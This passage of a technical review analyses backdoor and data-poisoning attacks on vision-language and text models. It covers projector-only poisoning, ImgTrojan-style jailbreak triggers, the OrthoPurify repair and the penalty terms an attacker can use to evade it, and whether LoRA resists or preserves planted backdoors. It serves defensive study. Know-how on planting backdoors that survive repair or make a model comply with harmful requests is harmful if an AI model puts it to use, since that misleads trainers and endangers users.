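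A real LLaVA-1.5 projector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them and processes 576 patches per picture, so no single rank-one term describes it exactly. But *ProjLens* found something like the leak. On ordinary pictures, the average probability that the refusal model gave to each successive token of the refusal rose from 13.3% before poisoning to 50.9% after it, compared with 97.1% on triggered pictures.

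For a 20-token refusal, the 50.9% corresponds to about a one in 740,000 chance of producing the whole sentence, so it does not mean that the model refused half the time. Poisoning had made the refusal far more likely on ordinary pictures, but the model still answered them normally.

*ProjLens* also compared the projector's output for each picture before and after poisoning. The outputs for ordinary and triggered pictures had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 92% for the refusal attack and over 99% for the other three. When the researchers mapped the refusal attack's direction to vocabulary tokens, the strongest matches included pieces of the refusal, such as "I", "m" and "given", and less obvious tokens, such as "nor". This suggests that a projector can control a frozen language model by adding something like the beginning of the attacker's sentence to the representation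 of the picture.

According to *ProjLens*, a trigger works by changing the size of some image features, which makes them move further in the shared direction. *ProjLens* supports this with a correlation above 0.95 between the size of a patch's features and how far its output moved. But any change to a roughly linear projector moves large features further than small ones, so harmless fine-tuning might show the same correlation. A projector tuned on clean data would have been a useful control.

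Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, trained only LLaVA-1.5's projector, on 3,000 samples of which half were poisoned, and examined the effect inside the language model. On triggered pictures, the frozen language model's attention to the image was unusually high, and its attention to the user's text was correspondingly low. For patch triggers, the excess attention fell on the patch itself. When Zhang and colleagues forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the picture, the backdoor stopped working, even with the trigger still present. Blurring or otherwise altering the pixels had much less effect.

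The backdoor therefore depends on the language model's normal computation, which the poisoned projector uses without changing the model's weights, so freezing those weights does not prevent the attack. Zhang and colleagues found the abnormal attention easiest to detect in layers 10 to 24 of the 32, where earlier research suggests that information from the image starts to shape the answer. The middle layers that were most effective in the ImgTrojan experiment are presumably in the same range, although that agreement is only suggestive.

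### Why the jailbreak text may have needed the language layers

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that producing a fixed phrase requires only one new link, from the trigger to the phrase, and the projector can supply it. ImgTrojan requires the model to output a long, specific text and then follow it. Both steps happen in the language model, which may have to change to do them reliably. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but other results from Tao and colleagues help show which step failed.

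In an untuned LLaVA-1.5, typing the fiction text before a harmful request succeeded 69.2% of the time, and the role-play text succeeded 48.6% of the time. Training only the projector does not change the language model, so if the trained model had recited these texts, the success rates should have been similar. They were 8.8% for the fiction text and 22.3% for the role-play text, which suggests that the model usually failed to recite them.

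Once the language layers have been trained, reciting a text seems to work about as well as typing it. In the model poisoned with the role-play text, the photograph succeeded 83.5% of the time and the typed text 81.2%. With the fiction text, the rates were 28.1% and 22.4%. The language layers had learned more than the words, because poisoned training also changed how often the model obeyed each text when a user typed it. The rate rose from 48.6% to 81.2% for the role-play text and fell from 69.2% to 22.4% for the fiction text. This may also be why training only four language layers worked better than standard training on the fiction text, if the smaller change preserved more of the model's original tendency to obey it.

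The pattern may not hold for other models. Tao and colleagues tested Qwen-VL-Chat on requests for which the typed texts always succeeded, but the photographs succeeded only 30.1% and 23.1% of the time. They suggest that Qwen's chat format clearly marks who is speaking, so a text in the model's own reply influences the model less than the same text from the user.

The two sets of experiments also differ in the trigger. A patch gives every poisoned picture the same new feature, while ImgTrojan's 92 photographs have nothing in common except that the attacker chose them. In the rank-one example, the projector could respond to 92 photographs with unrelated directions t₁ to t₉₂ by adding

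v(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₉₂)ᵀ

Each poisoned photograph would then shift by v, as intended, but an ordinary picture with a component of 0.1 along each direction would shift by 9.2v. This is an extreme case, and a real projector could use more directions and its nonlinear layer to separate the pictures. Still, the example shows why it might be harder to train a projector to pick out a collection of ordinary photographs than to respond to a patch.

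The poison rate could also explain part of the gap. Tao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in *ImgTrojan*, while the projector-only tests by Yang and colleagues and in *ProjLens* used at least 10%. Nobody knows how well the ordinary triggers would work in a projector at 1%.

The number of trainable weights also differs. Yang and colleagues count 7.06 billion weights in LLaVA-1.5, with 324 million in the vision encoder and projector combined. Four language layers therefore have roughly 800 million, many times more than the projector. A larger trainable part can memorize more, wherever it is in the model. The learning rate may matter too, because a rate that suits large language layers could be too low for a small projector. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* found that higher learning rates generally made its attacks more successful and lowered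 accuracy on clean inputs.

Finally, the papers measured attack success differently. Tests with ordinary triggers check the output for a phrase, while Tao and colleagues asked a judge whether the answer was harmful. If a model recited the jailbreak text perfectly and then refused the request, the attack would succeed under a phrase test but fail under theirs. A fairer comparison would train only the projector on both kinds of poison, at the same rates, and report separately how often the model recites the text and how often it complies with the request.

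Projector-only training does not reliably protect against ordinary triggers. It might hinder attacks like ImgTrojan, but the only evidence so far is a single experiment with two texts. None of these experiments tested feature collisions, but the rank-one example suggests that a projector could learn them. In that case, t would be the direction of check-engine features and v the shift toward a low-fuel description. A real check-engine photograph already contains t, so it would trigger the shift without any added mark.

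### What poisoning does to the projector's weights

A trainer who suspects the data might hope to spot a backdoor as an unusually large weight update, meaning the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's. Yang and colleagues found that this doesn't work. They used singular value decomposition, which writes an update ΔW as a sum of rank-one terms like the one in the example:

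ΔW = σ₁v₁t₁ᵀ + σ₂v₂t₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input direction tᵢ and adds to the output along vᵢ, with its strength given by the singular value σᵢ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. For all six attacks, the singular values of the poisoned update were nearly identical to those of an update from clean data, so training on poisoned data changed the projector by about as much as training on clean data.

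The difference was in the input directions. Yang and colleagues measured the principal angles between the five strongest input directions of the poisoned update and the five strongest of the clean one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the span of one set and any direction in the span of the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already matched. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of B_pᵀB_c, where the columns of B_p and B_c are the poisoned and clean directions. An angle near 0° means that both updates use the direction, and an angle near 90° means that only one does.

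In each of the six attacks, most of the angles were below 30°, but one was above 70°. Yang and colleagues call this direction hijacking, because the poisoned training seems to have diverted a direction from the ordinary task to the backdoor.

They tested this by removing the divergent directions. If D is a matrix whose columns are those directions, the repaired weights are

W_repaired = W_poisoned − ΔW D Dᵀ

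In the rank-one example, D would be t, and the formula would subtract v tᵀ. On the real models, removing the divergent directions reduced attack success to zero. Keeping only those directions and discarding the rest of the update left a low success rate, whereas in the example v tᵀ alone would be enough for the attack. The real backdoor evidently also depends on changes that the projector makes for the ordinary task.

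Removing other directions worked less reliably. For BadNet, taking out the three most divergent of the ten strongest directions removed 3.4% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared weights) and stopped the attack completely. Removing three random directions left an average attack success rate of 70.7%, with wide variation between trials. Removing the three that best matched clean training left a success rate of 83.8% and lowered the caption score from 121.5 to 112.7. When Yang and colleagues removed the best-matched directions for WaNet and ISSBA, the success rates of both attacks also fell to zero, but captions got worse. For these two attacks, the control therefore doesn't show that only the divergent directions matter.

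*ProjLens* also found that a few directions in the poisoned update account for much of a backdoor's effect. Adding only the strongest direction from each layer's update to a clean projector did not produce the refusal attack, but adding the strongest three per layer made it work 75.4% of the time. This raises the question of whether limiting the rank of an adapter could keep a backdoor out.

Removing the strongest directions had mixed results in *ProjLens*. For the refusal attack, removing one direction from the second layer raised accuracy from 6.0% to 65.6%, apparently on triggered pictures, where the poisoned model had refused nearly every question. For the attack that added a sentence to captions, removing up to five directions barely changed the caption score, which stayed far below the score for ordinary pictures. *ProjLens* chose directions by strength, with no clean model for comparison,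 so it could easily have removed useful directions and left some of the backdoor behind.

### Repairing a poisoned projector

Yang and colleagues used their finding to design a repair method called OrthoPurify. A defender usually has no cleanly tuned copy of the model to compare with, so the method makes a rough one by training the base projector for eight steps on 64 clean samples. This copy is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle early, since the divergent directions found with it after only two steps already had a similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model. OrthoPurify then removes any of the poisoned update's ten strongest directions whose angle to the rough copy exceeds 50°.

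The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card in a BadNet test. Across two models, two tasks and six attacks, it reduced the attack success rate to zero on 512 test images in each case, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

Clean performance mostly held up, but LLaVA's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 61.4% in the VLOOD attack on VQAv2, and the BadNet model's caption score fell from 121.5 to 111.8 when the 64 clean samples came from a different photograph collection. The Qwen3-VL caption results are weaker evidence because Yang and colleagues' models scored 25 to 79 before repair, while Liu and colleagues' poisoned versions of the same model scored 122 to 128.

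An honest trainer could use this repair without knowing whether the data contained poison, as long as the 64 samples were trustworthy. The repair can't show whether a backdoor was there, because it still found directions to remove when Yang and colleagues applied it to models tuned only on clean data. Three of those four models kept or improved their scores, and the fourth lost about four points of accuracy on VQAv2.

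Liu and colleagues found that small disturbances to a poisoned projector's weights raised its loss on clean samples more than the same disturbances did in a clean projector. Their repair method finds the most sensitive output channels in each projector layer and resets them to their base weights. In the rank-one example, this would erase some of the numbers in v, while OrthoPurify would remove t. On COCO, the method reduced the success rates of all six attacks to 1.7% or less on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, with caption scores within about five points of the poisoned models'.

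Resetting randomly chosen channels also weakened the attacks considerably. Their success rates fell to between 0.7% and 34.1% on LLaVA but stayed between 16.4% and 67.8% on Qwen3-VL. At least in LLaVA, the backdoor seems to depend on many output channels at once, so undoing part of the projector's training can disable it even when that part is chosen at random.

### Training more than the projector

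Yang and colleagues also planted backdoors while training larger parts of LLaVA-1.5, and their results are the most direct comparison of training scopes for ordinary triggers. In each pair of figures, the first is for BadNet and the second is for TrojVLM.

| Parts trained | ASR | Caption score (CIDEr) | ASR after OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | 99.4% / 100% | 121.5 / 107.7 | 0% / 0% |
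| Vision encoder and projector | 100% / 100% | 125.7 / 122.9 | 0% / 0% |
| Whole model | 100% / 100% | 131.2 / 128.5 | 0% / 0% |

Training only the projector produced worse captions than training the whole model and didn't usefully reduce attack success. But because every attack success rate was at or near 100%, the comparison can't show whether the choice of which parts to train makes the model slightly harder to poison. Testing that would require lower poison rates, at which some of the attacks begin to fail.

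Yang and colleagues also tested OrthoPurify on BadVision, an attack that tampers directly with the vision encoder's weights. The attack's success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, close to the 2.7% reported for a clean model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep useful changes an encoder has learned since its release. If the encoder has no such changes, the result has little practical value, because the method needs the original weights and a defender who has them can simply use them instead.

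Attackers who know about OrthoPurify can try to evade it. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the attacker penalized large singular values during training to spread the backdoor over weaker directions. This cut the largest singular value by 63%, but the attack still worked at least 99% of the time before repair, so making the update's strongest directions much weaker was not enough to prevent the backdoor. After repair, the attack worked at most 7.6% of the time.

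In another test, the attacker penalized any part of the projector's update that used directions outside those of clean training:

L = L_CE + λ‖ΔW(I − BBᵀ)‖²

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, B contains the main input directions of the rough clean copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The results for BadNet were as follows.

| λ | ASR before repair | CIDEr before repair | ASR after OrthoPurify at 50° |
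|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 112.7 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 122.4 | 95.3% |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 123.3 | 91.4% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 122.8 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 118.4 | 0% |

With a moderate penalty, the standard repair missed the backdoor, but lowering the angle threshold to 20° stopped the attack at every value of λ. With a slightly stronger penalty, the model did not learn the backdoor at all and still wrote good captions.

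An honest trainer could add the same penalty as a defense, using a small set of trusted samples to find the clean directions, although Yang and colleagues present this as a dilemma for the attacker. The penalty would limit how the projector's weights can change, which freezing the rest of the model does not do. In their experiment, it blocked a trigger that projector-only training did not. The evidence comes from one patch attack on one model. The right strength would also be hard to choose in advance, since attack success fell from 93.8% to 5.5% when the strength rose from 0.27 to 0.28. A trainer who set it slightly too low would keep the backdoor and make it harder to remove.

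## Low-rank adapters

The projector backdoors that Yang and colleagues studied depended on only a few directions in the weight update. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits how many directions an update can have, so it might leave too few for a backdoor. Many developers already use LoRA to save memory, and they would get this protection with no extra work.

The evidence so far is mixed. In text classifiers, LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning did, but it was harmed more by wrong labels. In a comparison on LLaVA-1.5, LoRA had no advantage against backdoors, and some backdoors worked considerably better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

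### What LoRA trains

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by one or more weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix, W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d. The rank is r, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. Training changes only A and B. A starts with small random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model.

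A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

Matrix A reduces an input to this layer from 4,096 numbers to eight. Matrix B then turns these into a change in the layer's output. If A gives the same eight numbers for two inputs, the adapter makes the same change to both outputs.

The trainer can merge BA into W after training or keep it as a separate file. Deleting a separate adapter restores the base matrix exactly and removes anything the adapter learned from poisoned data. It doesn't undo changes to parts that the trainer updated in full, which in vision-language models often include the projector.

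### Few parameters, low rank and small changes

An update can have few trainable parameters, a low rank or a small size, and none of these properties guarantees the others. The table shows how an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have some of these properties without the others.

| Update | Numbers trained | Highest possible rank | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA at rank 8 | 65,536 | 8 | No limit |
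| Changing only the diagonal of W | 4,096 | 4,096 | No limit |
| Full fine-tuning with a strong distance penalty | 16.8 million | 4,096 | Small |

LoRA limits the number of trained parameters and the rank of the update, but not the update's size. The update can still change all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, and multiplying B by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times larger without raising its rank. In practice LoRA updates tend to be small, though nothing in the formula requires this. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) measured updates in two families of text models, BERT and RoBERTa, and found that the updates' largest singular values were far below those of the base weights.

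The distinction matters because memorizing a long jailbreak text, or 92 unrelated photographs, might take many parameters, while a simple trigger backdoor needs very little rank. In the projector example, the whole backdoor was the rank-one term v tᵀ, where t is the trigger's direction and v is the shift toward the attacker's phrase. An adapter of any rank can store this term by using tᵀ as one row of A and v as one column of B.

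Real backdoors seem to need more than one direction. The refusal attack in *ProjLens* failed with one direction per projector layer but usually worked with three. A rank-8 adapter would have room for three, although the ordinary task has to use the same eight directions. A low rank therefore can't rule out this kind of backdoor, but it might make one harder to learn.

### Why LoRA might learn a backdoor less easily

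Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, developed a theory of this. They start from what they call training-time robustness, which is high if adding poison to the training data barely changes the weight update. If ΔΘ is the update from clean data and ΔΘ̃ is the update from poisoned data, the quantity of interest is the average of

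‖ΔΘ − ΔΘ̃‖

over the course of training. This is hard to analyze, because it changes at every step and some weights matter much more than others. Liang and colleagues therefore replace it with a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x)ᵀ∇F(x′)

Here ∇F(x), the gradient of the model's output for the input x, lists how strongly each weight affects that output. The kernel multiplies the gradients for two inputs, x and x′, entry by entry and adds up the results. It indicates how much a training step on x′ would move the model's output for x. If the kernel is zero, a small step on one input leaves the output for the other unchanged.

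Liang and colleagues apply the kernel to a clean sample and its poisoned version and treat a larger value as a sign of lower robustness. This interpretation is questionable because, for gradients of a fixed length, a larger kernel means the two gradients are more alike, so swapping the clean sample for the poisoned one would change the update less. The interpretation makes sense only if LoRA mainly shortens the gradients, making every update smaller, as it does at the start of training.

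Consider a single layer, and let h and h′ be its inputs for two samples. The layer's own contribution to the kernel is

hᵀh′ under full fine-tuning, and hᵀAᵀAh′ under LoRA.

The difference arises because B starts at zero. Changing A then has no effect on the output, so only B changes in the first step, and its input is Ah instead of h. The matrix AᵀA therefore acts as a filter on the layer's inputs. It scales each independent direction by the corresponding eigenvalue, whereas full fine-tuning scales every direction by 1.

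With the usual initialization, the entries of A have a variance of 1/(3n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. When r is much smaller than n, AᵀA has r eigenvalues near 1/3, and the other n − r are zero. For 4,096 inputs and rank 8, AᵀA scales eight directions to about a third of their strength and blocks the other 4,088.

Liang and colleagues' statement of the theorem mistakenly assigns these eigenvalues to the difference between the two filters, AᵀA − I, while also saying that this difference has no positive eigenvalues. The correct eigenvalues of AᵀA − I are about −2/3 for the r directions and −1 for the rest. The proof uses the right values for AᵀA, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that LoRA's filter is weaker in every direction.

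Liang and colleagues then use information geometry to describe how many distinct directions the training data can push the model in. LoRA scores lower on their measures, and they conclude that this makes it more resistant to backdoors but more vulnerable to flipped labels. A backdoor attacker wants the model to learn the trigger without disturbing its ordinary behavior, so the gradients for clean and triggered samples should be nearly independent, which is harder to achieve with fewer directions available. Flipped labels do the most damage when the gradients of the mislabeled samples overlap with those of the clean samples, and having fewer directions increases that overlap.

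These predictions come from an informal argument added to the theorem. The theorem implies only that LoRA initially responds less to all data, whether clean or poisoned. Averaged over the random choice of A, the filter AᵀA is the identity matrix multiplied by r/(3n), which is 1/1,536 in the example. On average, LoRA therefore weakens the response to a trigger and the response to the ordinary task by the same factor, and a higher learning rate can make up for some of that. However, any single draw of eight random directions may pick up a particular trigger fairly well or almost miss it.

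The theory also leaves out the factor α/r from LoRA's formula. Liang and colleagues' experiments used α = 16 and r = 8 by default, which doubles the update and multiplies the kernel by four. The eight eigenvalues then become 4/3, so LoRA would respond more strongly than full fine-tuning in those eight directions. It would still block the other 4,088.

How long these triggers stay blocked depends on how well the theory's main assumptions hold, namely that the network is infinitely wide and the kernel stays fixed throughout training. In a real model, B is no longer zero after the first step, so A begins to learn too, and one of its rows can turn toward the trigger's direction. Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some fine-tuning of language models stays close to the fixed-kernel case, but they also use changes in A to explain a result that did not fit their theory. The analysis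 gives a reason to expect LoRA to learn some backdoors more slowly, but it doesn't show that LoRA can't learn them.

### Tests on text models

Liang and colleagues tested their predictions on BERT-large, a text model that predates today's chat models. They used six binary classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They ran each experiment five times and set LoRA's rank to 8 except when varying it.

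The untargeted attack flipped a share of the training labels at random. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the share flipped. The gap was small for film reviews (SST-2) and larger for two tasks about questions, QNLI and QQP.

The backdoor attack added a short string of characters, the trigger, to some training texts and gave those texts the attacker's label. The evaluation then added the same trigger to the test texts and measured how often the model still gave the right label. LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on tasks such as SST-2 and QQP, and about equally well on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Both methods maintained their performance on texts without the trigger, so LoRA's advantage did not come from a general failure to learn.

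Low-rank LoRA trained at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, which complicates the comparison. Liang and colleagues chose the rates so that both methods would perform well, and identical rates would not have been fair either, because LoRA responds more weakly at first. But a higher rate may make a model fit wrong labels faster, which could account for some of the damage from label flipping. It is less likely to explain the backdoor result, since the paper on stealthy semantic manipulation generally found that higher rates helped attackers.

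Liang and colleagues also tried four more elaborate backdoors and reported accuracy, precision and recall on triggered texts. The last two columns show the attack success rate calculated from these figures, which is how often the model gave the attacker's label to texts that should have had the other label. The calculation assumes that the attacker's label was the positive one in each case, as it was in the main tests.

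| Backdoor | Accuracy, full fine-tuning | Accuracy, LoRA | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.9% | 89.1% | about 33% | about 19% |
| Poisoned samples with correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% | about 12% | about 11% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% | about 99% | about 96% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.3% | 85.5% | about 49% | about 27% |

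LoRA clearly helped against the backdoor with several triggers and the one triggered by a writing style. The other two rows give little evidence of whether LoRA helps. By the same calculation, models tuned on clean data made this error on about 8% of texts, so the attack with correct labels hardly worked under either method. The instruction attack worked almost every time under both.

The advantage was also small in a generative model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B to follow instructions and poisoned 2% of the data so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests.

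| Backdoor | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

Liang and colleagues read this as confirming their earlier results, but all six rates match whole numbers of successes out of 99. If there were 99 test requests, the gaps are only six, four and two requests, which could easily be chance. Even if the gaps are real, a trigger that works 85% of the time is not much safer than one that works 91%.

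*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise reports that poisoned training data reliably plants backdoors in LoRA adapters for text models, and presents this as evidence against the assumption that an adapter's small size limits what an attacker can do. It adds that people who do no training themselves are also at risk, because public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters uploaded by strangers, and users often merge them into their models after only a quick check.

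### The effects of rank and initialization

Liang and colleagues varied the rank from 4 to 512. Accuracy after clean training was stable across this range. With flipped labels, accuracy fell sharply once the rank dropped below a threshold (16 for SST-2). Resistance to backdoors fell as the rank rose. A trainer who lowers the rank to resist backdoors may therefore make the model more vulnerable to wrong labels.

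However, high-rank LoRA also used a tenth of the learning rate of low-rank LoRA, the same rate as full fine-tuning, and this difference alone could produce a jump in the results. The scaling factor α/r may have changed too. If α stayed at 16, α/r fell from 4 at rank 4 to about 0.03 at rank 512. Isolating the effect of rank would require retuning the learning rate and scale at each rank and comparing models with equal clean performance.

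*AttackVLA* (2025) found a similar effect of rank in a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions and outputs movements for a robot. Its backdoor attack became more successful as the LoRA rank rose from 4 to 32, so the attacker chose 32. The same pattern would appear if a higher rank simply helped the model learn all its training data, including the poison.

Initialization had a weaker effect. The theory predicts that smaller starting values in A strengthen resistance to backdoors and weaken resistance to flipped labels. Liang and colleagues varied the variance scale from 0.001 to 2, with 1/3 as the default. Smaller values helped against backdoors but made almost no difference with flipped labels. They attribute this mismatch with the theory to A changing during training.

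Two other ways of drawing the starting values gave mixed results when 0.15% of the data was poisoned. With Xavier initialization, accuracy under the backdoor attack fell from 91.3% to 88.5% as the scale rose from 0.33 to 2, but the standard deviation between runs at the largest scale was 6.4 points. With Gaussian initialization, accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.6%. Reducing the starting values has little downside but probably won't help much.

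### Poison that works through LoRA in vision-language models

Some of the poisons from earlier sections worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Xu and colleagues used it for the dashboard-light attack, and Tao and colleagues used it when they trained four language layers at a time on the ImgTrojan data. LoRA therefore doesn't reliably stop either poison, but determining whether it weakens them would require running the same attacks with full fine-tuning for comparison.

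*BackdoorVLM* makes such a comparison for a patch trigger on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. About 5% of the training data was poisoned. Both methods trained the language model and the projector and kept the vision encoder frozen. The attack had five versions, each with a different goal. Clean performance is shown as the CIDEr caption score followed by the VQAv2 score.

| What the trigger should do | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA | Clean performance, full fine-tuning | Clean performance, LoRA |
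|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model refuse | 99.3% | 99.5% | 125.2 / 75.2 | 122.3 / 74.0 |
| Add a fixed sentence | 95.5% | 99.4% | 125.5 / 75.3 | 122.0 / 74.1 |
| Make the model accept harmful requests | 97.1% | 99.6% | 125.6 / 75.4 | 121.8 / 74.5 |
| Make it call a car a banana | 64.8% | 82.3% | 124.4 / 75.1 | 122.6 / 74.0 |
| Make it describe the Mona Lisa | 59.5% | 93.6% | 125.6 / 75.3 | 123.1 / 74.1 |

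LoRA had the higher attack success rate in every row. Without the trigger, none of these models showed the attacker's behavior more than 0.7% of the time, so the trigger accounts for nearly all of the success.

The gaps in the first three rows are too small to mean much, because *BackdoorVLM* also contains what seems to be a second run of the five fully fine-tuned attacks, whose success rates differ from those in the table by up to 6.9 points. The larger gaps for the banana and the Mona Lisa shrink from 17.5 and 34.1 points to 10.6 and 28.2 when measured against the second run, but LoRA is still clearly more vulnerable.

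LoRA's lower clean scores may also be due to chance or settings. In the second run, full fine-tuning scored about 121.5 on captions and 74.3 on questions, no better than LoRA.

The results were less one-sided when *BackdoorVLM* also trained the vision encoder. The attack then succeeded at least 98.4% of the time on four of the five goals with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. On the fifth, making the model call cars bananas, it succeeded 77.1% of the time with full fine-tuning and only 21.1% with LoRA. This gap doesn't clearly favor LoRA, because the LoRA model also called cars bananas 12.8% of the time without the trigger. It had partly learned the swap, but not to limit it to images with the patch. It also learned the ordinary task less well, scoring 72.4 on VQAv2 against 74.3 for full fine-tuning.

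These experiments compare two training recipes, so they can't isolate the effect of low rank. *BackdoorVLM* reports neither the rank of its adapters nor a separate learning rate for them, and it acknowledges that each method would need its own settings to balance attack success and clean performance. A LoRA run with a much lower rank might have given a different result.

The contrast with the text classifiers has several possible explanations, one of which is the amount of poison. If LoRA mostly delays the learning of a backdoor, the delay should matter when poisoned samples are scarce but not when they are plentiful. Liang and colleagues found differences in some tests with 0.15% of the data poisoned, while *BackdoorVLM* used more than 30 times that share. At about 1%, the patch failed completely under full fine-tuning for three of the five goals, so a comparison between 1% and 5% would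 be more informative. The amount of poison can explain why LoRA loses its advantage, but not why it does worse.

Another possibility is that LoRA limits only part of a vision-language model. Trainers often put adapters on the language model but also train the projector, which can hold an ordinary trigger backdoor by itself. If the projector has no rank limit, limiting the language layers may give little protection.

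*BackdoorVLM* also tested the feature-collision method behind the dashboard-light attack, using full fine-tuning and about 1% poison. It never succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL. The attack had to make the model identify a banana in place of a car, while Xu and colleagues paired similar things, such as two warning lights or two politicians. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to this difference, which seems reasonable. The result therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning stops feature collisions while LoRA lets them through.

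It is also uncertain whether LoRA makes vision-language models more vulnerable to wrong answers in the fine-tuning data. The theory and the BERT experiments suggest that it would. However, Liang and colleagues note that the effect may not be visible when a model is far larger than its task requires, which could well be true of a 7-billion-parameter model learning to count giraffes.

### When the base model already contains a backdoor

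LoRA does worse when the backdoor is in the base model and the fine-tuning data is clean, because the backdoor is then part of the frozen matrix W. The adapter can only add an update that outweighs it.

Luong and Chen compare the two methods on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, all text models. The attacker first trained a backdoor into each model, using data from a related task, until the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The trigger was either a rare word or an ordinary sentence. An honest trainer then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from an earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues. The table gives the range across the three models and two triggers.

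| Clean fine-tuning task | Remaining ASR, full fine-tuning | Remaining ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 9.4–77.6% | 87.1–100% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 20.3–99.6% | 84.2–100% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 98.3–100% | 99.8–100% |

The trainer would have had little reason to suspect a problem. LLaMA, for example, classified 95.9% of ordinary film reviews correctly after LoRA tuning and 92.2% after full fine-tuning. The rare-word trigger still worked 100% of the time in the LoRA model and 33.7% of the time in the fully fine-tuned one.

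Full fine-tuning was not dependable either. On the grammar task, it failed completely to remove a backdoor that the attacker had planted using film reviews. Clean training on a different task may do little to change what the model learned about the trigger.

It is tempting to blame LoRA's failure on its low rank, but Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the update matter more. They analyze a simplified model in which a single matrix turns the input into a score for each label. Let s be the factor that multiplies BA, which is normally α/r. In this model, the correct label is certain to beat the attacker's label on a triggered input once s exceeds

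s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and of BA, so their ratio compares the sizes of the two. ρ_bd measures how strongly the base model favors the attacker's label when the trigger is present. ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favors the correct label, minus the trigger's largest possible interference with it. If ρ_eff is not positive, the result gives no guarantee at any scale.

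With invented values of σ_pre = 20, σ_Δ = 1, ρ_bd = 0.5 and ρ_eff = 0.25, the threshold is 2 × 20 = 40. The usual scale for α = 16 and r = 8 is 2, so the update would be 20 times too weak to meet the condition. Rank doesn't appear in the formula, and a rank-one update could pass the threshold if it were large enough and pointed in the right direction.

Luong and Chen checked this by multiplying a trained LoRA update in LLaMA by increasingly large factors. The backdoor almost always worked at small and moderate scales, then failed abruptly as the scale increased further. The rank stayed the same throughout, which is good evidence that low rank alone did not protect the backdoor. Enlarging the update was not a satisfactory repair, though, because clean accuracy also fell at very large scales. Their method, RoRA, adds regularization during training so that less enlargement is needed.

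The formula is not an exact test for real models. Even in the simplified case, exceeding the threshold guarantees that the backdoor fails, but the backdoor may also fail below it.

Luong and Chen also suggest that LoRA updates are weak because the poisoned models already perform well on the new task, which leaves the adapter little to learn. That fits BERT, which scored about 76% on film reviews before any clean tuning, but not LLaMA, which scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The adapter must have learned a great deal to bring LLaMA to about 96%, yet both backdoors still worked every time.

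## Keeping the weights close to the base model

LoRA limits how many directions a weight update can use, but not how large the update can be. A trainer can limit the size instead, either by penalizing movement away from the base model during fine-tuning or by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward the base weights. If the base model is sound and the poison needs a large weight change, this should weaken the poison's effect.

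A simple calculation suggests that keeping the weights close to the base model will weaken only some poisons. A penalty on distance from the base weights mainly suppresses whatever has little support in the training data, such as a rare, faint poison or a rare skill the trainer wants. It may barely weaken a trigger that strongly changes the image features. The closest experiment on a vision-language model, by Yang and colleagues, fits this prediction. Nobody seems to have published a test of the standard methods on poisoned vision-language fine-tuning, so most of the other evidence comes from text models and CLIP classifiers.

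### Four ways to stay close

Let w stand for all the trained weights and w₀ for their values in the base model. The most direct method adds the squared distance between them to the training loss:

L = L_task + (k/2)‖w − w₀‖²

A larger k keeps the weights closer to the base model. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call this penalty L2-SP, with SP for "starting point". They tested it on image classifiers with clean data. On a task with 120 dog breeds, it raised accuracy to 85.1%, from 81.4% with ordinary weight decay. It also did better than weight decay combined with freezing the first layers, and it added less than 1% to the computation in each training step.

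Weight decay uses the same formula without w₀:

L = L_task + (k/2)‖w‖²

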